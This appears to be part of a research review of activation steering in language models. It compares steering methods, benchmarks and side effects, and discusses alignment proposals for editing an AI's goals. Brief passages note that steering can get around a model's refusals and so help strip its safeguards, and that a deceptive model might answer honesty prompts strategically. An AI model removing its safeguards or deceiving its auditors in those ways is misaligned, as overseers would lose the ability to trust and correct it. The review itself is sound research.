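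Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked about as well on activations scaled to a length of 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance, so the information about these concepts is in the angle.

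They then turned activations to the same angle either by rotating them, which keeps their length fixed, or by adding as much of the vector as each token needed, which lets them grow longer. When the cosine between the activation and the concept direction was 0.7, rotation damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text much more than addition did. Making the rotated activations 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, while changing the effect on the concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

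Rotating an activation from a right angle with the steering direction to a cosine of 0.7, without changing its length, shrinks everything else in it to √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 of its former size. If the activation is also made 20% longer, the rest shrinks only to 0.86. The extra length is more likely to help by keeping the original content large relative to what later layers add to the residual stream than, as Aparin and Gaintseva suggest, by giving the activation more capacity for the rest of the context. These models rescale each activation before each layer, so the next layer receives almost the same input with or without the extra length.

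If an activation is at right angles to the steering vector, the added vector must be about 98% as long as the activation to raise their cosine to 0.7. The preference vector controlled Gemma's choices between tasks at only 6% of the activation's length, so length was probably not a factor there. It could matter more in Berg and Kaiser's experiments, where the strongest added vectors were 60–70% as long as the activation.

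Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the added steering vector grows, the rescaled activation approaches the vector's direction whatever the prompt, so the next-token probabilities come to depend on the vector alone. With a steering vector for "evil", the most likely tokens at a very high strength included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly".

### What nonlinear methods gain

Several newer methods let the push depend on the current activation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) does this with a similarity function k. In outline, it gives each activation a score and moves it in the direction that raises the score fastest:

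f(h) = (average of k(h, t) over target examples t) − (average of k(h, r) over examples r of the unwanted behaviour)

h' = h + α∇f(h)

If k is the dot product, the gradient ∇f is the ordinary difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, everywhere. If k is nonlinear, the gradient varies from point to point, giving a field of steering vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains a network to produce an intervention suited to each context.

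*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for goals and values. Its method maps activations into a space where certain curves become straight, adds a vector there and maps the result back. The first four rows below give the largest rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

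| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
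| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The curved method did better than straight vectors in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. Its largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, is hard to interpret because straight vectors barely moved any of the four multiple-choice behaviours in that model but had large effects on all four traits in free text. The researchers chose one layer for each model by how well it separated concepts. The best layer for separating a concept is often not the best for steering it, so a search over layers might have narrowed the gap.

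Raval and colleagues also grouped Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster had a different steering vector. They take this as a reason why curved steering helps, yet the straight vector did better for corrigibility in Llama. Some of the variation would appear even with a single true direction, because they clustered the negative examples, and the matching positive examples will tend to lie closer to the overall average. Each cluster's vector therefore picks up a component pointing back towards that average.

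Nonlinear methods have no clear advantage for steering human values either. In Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison, neither rotation nor a curved path raised the target value more than the plain difference in means did.

A nonlinear method can succeed where a straight vector fails even when the model represents the concept linearly, because the method has more ways to change the output, including ways that bypass that representation. Running the same method on shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from this flexibility.

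### A badly extracted vector or a nonlinear concept

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists, but only at the right layer and strength, and that most failures come from not finding them. They ranked layers by how well the individual differences agreed just before the model's reply, then searched only the top 15. This cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no loss in the final score.

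Other results support their view. Davarmanesh and colleagues made many more concepts steerable by choosing tokens and layers better, and changing the layer and strength made Gemma's preference vector far more effective. But searching over these settings doesn't fix everything. Robertson and colleagues also tried better ways of averaging the differences, which helped mainly with low-granularity concepts.

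Researchers could tell the explanations apart by extracting vectors from two random halves of the data in one context, then repeating this in other contexts. They would also train a single vector directly on the behaviour in all contexts at once and test it on new examples.

| Explanation | Vectors from two halves of one context | Vectors from different contexts | Single vector trained on all contexts |
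|---|---|---|---|
| Poor extraction | often disagree | often disagree | works |
| Direction turns with context | agree | point in different directions | works weakly, or only with a strong push |
| Effect changes sign | agree | nearly opposite | fails in some contexts |
| Curved encoding | agree for similar starting activations | depend on the starting activations | works for small pushes only |

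Noise alone can make vectors from different contexts look different, so the comparison needs a correction. If all the vectors come from equal numbers of examples, then approximately

true cosine = (cosine between contexts) / √(agreement in context A × agreement in context B)

where agreement is the cosine between the two halves. Suppose the cosine between contexts is 0.3. If the agreement is 0.4 in each, the corrected cosine is 0.75, and most of the apparent difference is noise. If the agreement is 0.95, the corrected cosine is 0.32, and the directions really do differ.

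The researchers should check separately for saturation, by measuring effects in log-odds, and for out-of-range activations, by no longer increasing the steering strength once the text degrades. They should also test the trained vector in free text and with new answer formats, because training can produce a vector that simply favours one answer label.

Qwen-3.5-122B would be a good model to test first, because the pilot on it skipped the relative depths where steering worked best in Gemma. If a vector trained on Qwen's choices works at those depths, the pilot failed because of its extraction method or choice of layer. If that vector fails but separate vectors for mathematics, writing and harmful requests each work on their own kind of task, Qwen's preferences probably don't share a single steerable direction.

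## Using directions to control a model's goals and values

A vector may reliably change a model's choices without controlling its goals. Two older proposals in AI safety would go further and edit a goal inside the system. They help clarify what a direction would have to do to count as setting a goal.

### Replacing the target of an internal search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes to "Just Retarget the Search". Suppose training produces a system that takes a description of a goal and searches for a plan that should achieve it. Researchers would find the system's internal concept for what they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and make that concept its target.

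This requires the system to have a concept close enough to the human one and a search that works on whatever goal it receives. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth gives route-finding as an example. An algorithm that accepts any start and end point can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, and can call itself to plan the leg to Sacramento.

If both assumptions hold, retargeting removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. How to choose a good target remains unsolved. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he expects researchers would need to retarget a system repeatedly during training.

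Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that real systems probably won't work this way. If a system compares ten plans, most of its behaviour comes from the process that generated them, so a new criterion for choosing among them may change little. Wentworth answered that a general search can generate its own shortcuts for a new goal, as people do when they take on an unfamiliar job. He would retarget only the outermost search and let the system keep setting its own subgoals. Shah saw no strong reason why this would fail in a system designed that way, but still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. One could retarget its search to have as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions are built for winning and would be of little use.

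Gilg and colleagues' preference vector makes Gemma favour whatever text they add it to. The vector is neither the concept nor the search target in Wentworth's scheme, and Gemma could choose between two tasks without searching over plans.

### Attaching value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, has described a plan that relies on a value function instead of a search. In the kind of AI he has in mind, one part produces thoughts, another gives each thought a valence, and the system acts on thoughts with high valence. In a simple version, the valence of a thought is a weighted sum over the concepts in it:

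V(thought) = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is how prominent concept i is in the thought and vᵢ is its valence. Byrnes compares the plan to making someone love the moon. Once "moon" has a high valence, moon posters and trips to the moon become attractive too. Researchers would do the same with the AI's concept of human flourishing.

Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and describes several ways it could fail. If researchers looked for the concept by showing the system videos of people discussing human flourishing, they might instead find the concept of someone saying those words. As the system learned more, the concept could split into separate parts, and nobody would control which part the system went on valuing. Useful subgoals would also need some valence of their own, and could compete with the original goal. Byrnes pursues a different approach in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

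Language models have no known component that works like this value function. The closest equivalent would be to add a preference vector v wherever a probe c detects the chosen concept:

h' = h + α(c·h)v

Suppose c·h is 2 for text about human flourishing and 0 for unrelated text. With α = 0.5, steering adds one unit of v to the first and nothing to the second. Gilg and colleagues chose by hand which tokens to steer, so their results don't show whether this automatic version would work. The probe would have to detect flourishing in unfamiliar situations, and the vector would need to have the same effect there. Mistakes by the probe would also do more damage than usual, because the model would start to favour whatever triggered the probe by accident.

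### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) partially tests whether a network's goal can be edited. It studies a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, as if it had two goals.

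Eleven channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Setting one number in one channel to +5.5 often made the network go to the matching place in the maze. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, this edit gave an average probability of 0.647 for each step along the direct route to the target, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it can recover from wrong moves. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit.

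They also computed a cheese vector, the difference between activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner had an effect when they added it but not when they subtracted it.

The cheese edits probably did not change the network's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and editing a cheese channel resembles giving the network a false location for the cheese. The goal may still be to reach the cheese, with only the information about its location changed. Similarly, a vector that made a harmless request look dangerous could make a language model refuse it without increasing the weight the model gives to avoiding danger.

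A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, tested similar methods on a network that collects three keys and a gem. Steering like that in the maze study worked far less well. In this network, the same channels responded to all the objects at different levels, and no object had separate channels of its own.

Adding the same number to every activation in a layer worked much better. In a maze where the agent could reach any object directly, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time without steering. With +4.8 added, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8, the red key 52% of the time.

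A uniform offset is a steering vector whose coordinates are all equal, so adding different amounts of a single direction selected different targets. Activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects objects. A positive offset therefore makes the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This again looks more like giving the agent a false picture of its situation than giving it a new goal. The thesis has no firm explanation for the effect of negative offsets, and its author warns that the offset may not work through the network's usual way of choosing a target.

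All of these approaches need a stable representation of what the goal is about, a causal link from that representation to choice, and the same meaning in new situations:

| Approach | Content of the goal | Link to choice | What has to hold in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | a concept, such as what the user intends | a search that accepts any target | the concept survives as the system learns more |
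| Attaching valence | a concept, such as human flourishing | a value function that adds up the parts of a plan | the right situations activate the concept |
| Editing the maze network | the position of the cheese | partial control of the route | specialised channels, which the key-collecting network lacked |
| Preference vector in Gemma | none in the vector, since researchers pick the text | near-total control over choices between two tasks | the vector keeps its effect, as it did for six other personas |

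### Why "this is going well" is not a goal

A direction for expected success, such as the value axis, lacks the first of these requirements. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x is by the model's own standards. In situation s, the model's assessment of an action a is

V(s, a) = E[U(x) | s, a]

U is the goal, and V is an estimate of how well the model will do by it. Suppose that steering raises every assessment by the same amount, b:

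V'(s, a) = V(s, a) + b

If the model rates one action at 0.7 and another at 0.4, adding 0.2 to both gives 0.9 and 0.6, and the model still picks the first because the added amount cancels out of every comparison. U hasn't changed either, so a model that was playing chess to win still plays to win, but its estimate of its chance of winning is higher.

The shift does matter when the model compares an assessment with a fixed threshold. Suppose the model restarts a proof whenever it rates its chance of success below 0.5. If steering raises a rating from 0.4 to 0.6, the model continues with a proof it should have restarted. This would explain why steering along the value axis reduces backtracking, including some that the model needed. An underconfident model might benefit from the same steering.

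In practice, steering may raise the model's assessments of some options more than others. If it does, the model's choices will change in ways that depend on how the direction overlaps with each option, not on anything the researcher specified.

Steering only one option, as Gilg and colleagues did, can change a model's choice without changing its goal. It raises the model's assessment of that option, but doesn't affect the next pair of options unless the researcher steers again. A model that had honesty as a stronger goal would also favour honest options that nobody had steered, even when that meant doing somewhat worse on its other goals. When Gilg and colleagues steered whole conversations instead, the persona determined what the vector promoted, so it made an evil character more evil.

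Changing the goal would mean changing U. If U(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x), where fᵢ might measure how much an outcome helps the user, the researcher has to change the weight wᵢ. Vectors for named values such as benevolence come closer because they include some of the goal's content. But if such a vector only makes the model write about benevolence, the weights may be unchanged.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

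Developers can also change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with both options on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

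| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929* |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
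| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

*For detection, a language model rated the text directly.

The probe and the difference in means were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the weaker ones for steering, which is further evidence that detection and steering are different problems.

The benchmark may be unfair to the difference in means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones in response to other instructions, so each vector also contains a difference in writing style and often in topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that taking about 90% of the training examples from one topic lowered the score of an ordinary mean-based vector from 0.565 to 0.306. The paper's own method, which keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, scored 0.543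 on the same skewed data.

Some of the weak results for sparse autoencoders also came from poorly chosen features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), selecting features by their effect on the model's output nearly tripled the scores.

Prompting still wins on AxBench, but not on every kind of target. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B in the study of contrastive subspaces:

| Test | No steering | Short prompt | Difference in means | Contrastive subspace |
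|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

AxBench takes its concepts from labels for autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words or topics. A model can easily mention the Golden Gate Bridge when told to, but instructions may be less effective at changing its temperament. However, the prompt was only a short instruction, and it made Gemma less truthful than it was with no prompt. The researchers also tuned the steering settings for each concept, so a better prompt might close much of the gap between prompting and steering.

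### Side effects

The most thorough comparison so far still favours prompts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Their training examples paired two responses to the same instruction, which avoids the mismatched instructions in AxBench. Besides the intended effect, they measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. In both models, any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects.

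They applied all single-layer methods at layer 20. In the smaller model, this is about three-quarters of the way through, and Wu and colleagues had found that the difference in means worked better at layer 10 (0.297 compared with 0.178). In the larger model, layer 20 is near the middle and was the better of the two layers Wu and colleagues tried, so the choice of layer is less likely to explain the result there.

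Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and trained vectors tended to offer a better trade-off between the two than vectors computed from averages. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant. A developer who checked only the target behaviour could therefore conclude that a vector had transferred well even though its overall effect had worsened.

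An average over many side effects can also hide a serious one. If one of ten measures falls by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.05. For a vector meant to improve a model's values, a fall in resistance to harmful requests would matter much more than the same fall in fluency. The benchmark also doesn't measure changes in values the vector wasn't meant to change, although steering one human value can shift closely related ones.

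Results for one trait may not apply to another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors, alone and in combinations of up to four. Traits that affect a text's overall structure and style were the easiest to steer, while unconventional styles and those that appear only in particular places were the hardest.

### Steering values with a prompt

Prompts can also change how often a model expresses a human value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) tested this by having a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked for the response to align with one of Schwartz's ten values. A classifier was then used to detect whether the value was present.

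Averaged over the ten values, naming the value raised the share of dialogues in which the classifier detected it from 55% to 82%. The share rose from 37% to 84% for self-direction, but only from 41% to 51% for conformity. Conformity also barely changed when Kim and colleagues steered other models with prompts.

The classifier is weak, with an average F1 score of 0.66 on its own test set (1 would be perfect). Its input also included the last turn of the original dialogue, so it may sometimes have detected the value in text that the model didn't write. As in the tests of value vectors, the model never had to give anything up for the value.

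### Learning to steer from two words

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, reports a case where steering did much better than a simple prompt. He built 800 pairs of template sentences, identical except that one used "honest" and the other "dishonest", and recorded the difference in activations before the model replied. He then trained an adjustment to the model's weights so that settings of +1 and −1 move this difference in opposite directions, with extra constraints to keep the text coherent. Training uses no labelled answers, but a small labelled set is needed afterwards to identify the honest setting.

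Clark tested his method on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. In Gemma-3-1B, steering changed 29.9% of answers in the intended direction and 1.9% in the wrong one, and it changed 2.1% of answers to unrelated questions. Prompting the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0% of answers in the intended direction, 1.3% in the wrong one, and 8.2% of answers to unrelated questions. Steering with a mean-difference vector changed no answers. On a score that combines these outcomes, Clark's method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting.

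That ratio probably overstates the advantage, because the prompt was very simple and a model with 1 billion parameters may be poor at following instructions. Clark describes his method as competitive with prompts written by a stronger language model, with wins on five of six values. Its scores varied by 5–7 points between training runs, and larger models needed more searching to get good results.

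Prompts for dishonesty also fail when a model refuses to play a dishonest character. Getting around that refusal is useful for testing how a model behaves without its usual restraint, but less useful to a developer who only wants a more honest model. Being able to get around refusals could also help someone remove a model's safeguards.

Clark's method also rotates parts of the weight matrices rather than pushing along a single direction. It therefore supports the idea that training can find a general control for honesty, but not that a linear direction is enough.

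### Steering during training and at run time

Run-time steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the developer can switch it off at once, but it has to stay on for as long as the developer wants the effect. Steering during training affects what the model learns, and the result remains after the vector is removed. The same vector can have opposite effects when used in these two ways, as the persona vector for "evil" does.

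Permanently changing a model doesn't necessarily change its goals. If a developer rewarded a model for scoring high on an evaluative direction, training could raise the score by changing how the model represents success or goodness, without changing what it pursues. The direction would then also stop working as a monitor. It would be safer to train with one direction and check the result using both a second direction not used in training and the model's behaviour in new tasks.

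### The case for steering

A steering vector computed as a difference in means needs only a few hundred examples and no training, and adding it to the model takes very little computation. A developer can also try several strengths, compare the results with the unsteered model and stop steering if something goes wrong, which is much harder after fine-tuning.

Steering doesn't depend on a model's descriptions of itself. An auditor can ask the same question with and without an honesty vector applied. A changed answer is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't reveal which answer was sincere. Prompting the model to be honest gives weaker evidence, because a deceptive model could respond strategically to the request.

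The best results are strong, especially the preference vector's control over Gemma's choices under several personas. Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that evaluative directions are not limited to small open models. Choosing better layers, tokens or training examples may eliminate some of the failures elsewhere.

### The case for caution

A vector can strongly control a model's choices but have little control over its goals. Removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, so steering may override the model's usual way of choosing rather than change it. Zhou and Ackerman's results also suggest that a vector could change which option a model picks without affecting what it works towards afterwards.

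Researchers can test for the confounds they think of, such as the persona or the answer format, but a deployed model will be used under combinations of conditions that nobody tested. One of these combinations could reverse a vector's effect, as Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation did.

Long agent tasks make these problems worse, because an agent acts on its own earlier output. Suppose steering causes a serious error on 0.5% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

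1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same vector would look almost harmless in a test with single replies. Real errors won't be independent. An agent may notice and repair some of them, but a vector that raises the agent's confidence could make it less likely to check for errors.

In a direct test, researchers would give an agent a long task in which a value, such as honesty with a client, conflicts with finishing quickly. They would compare the agent's behaviour under a value vector, a good prompt, a random vector that disturbs the model equally, and no steering. They would record whether the agent gives up time or reward to be honest, looks for honest options that nobody offered, and still corrects its mistakes. Switching the vector off halfway would show whether the agent's later behaviour depends on the vector or on the plans and notes it has already written.
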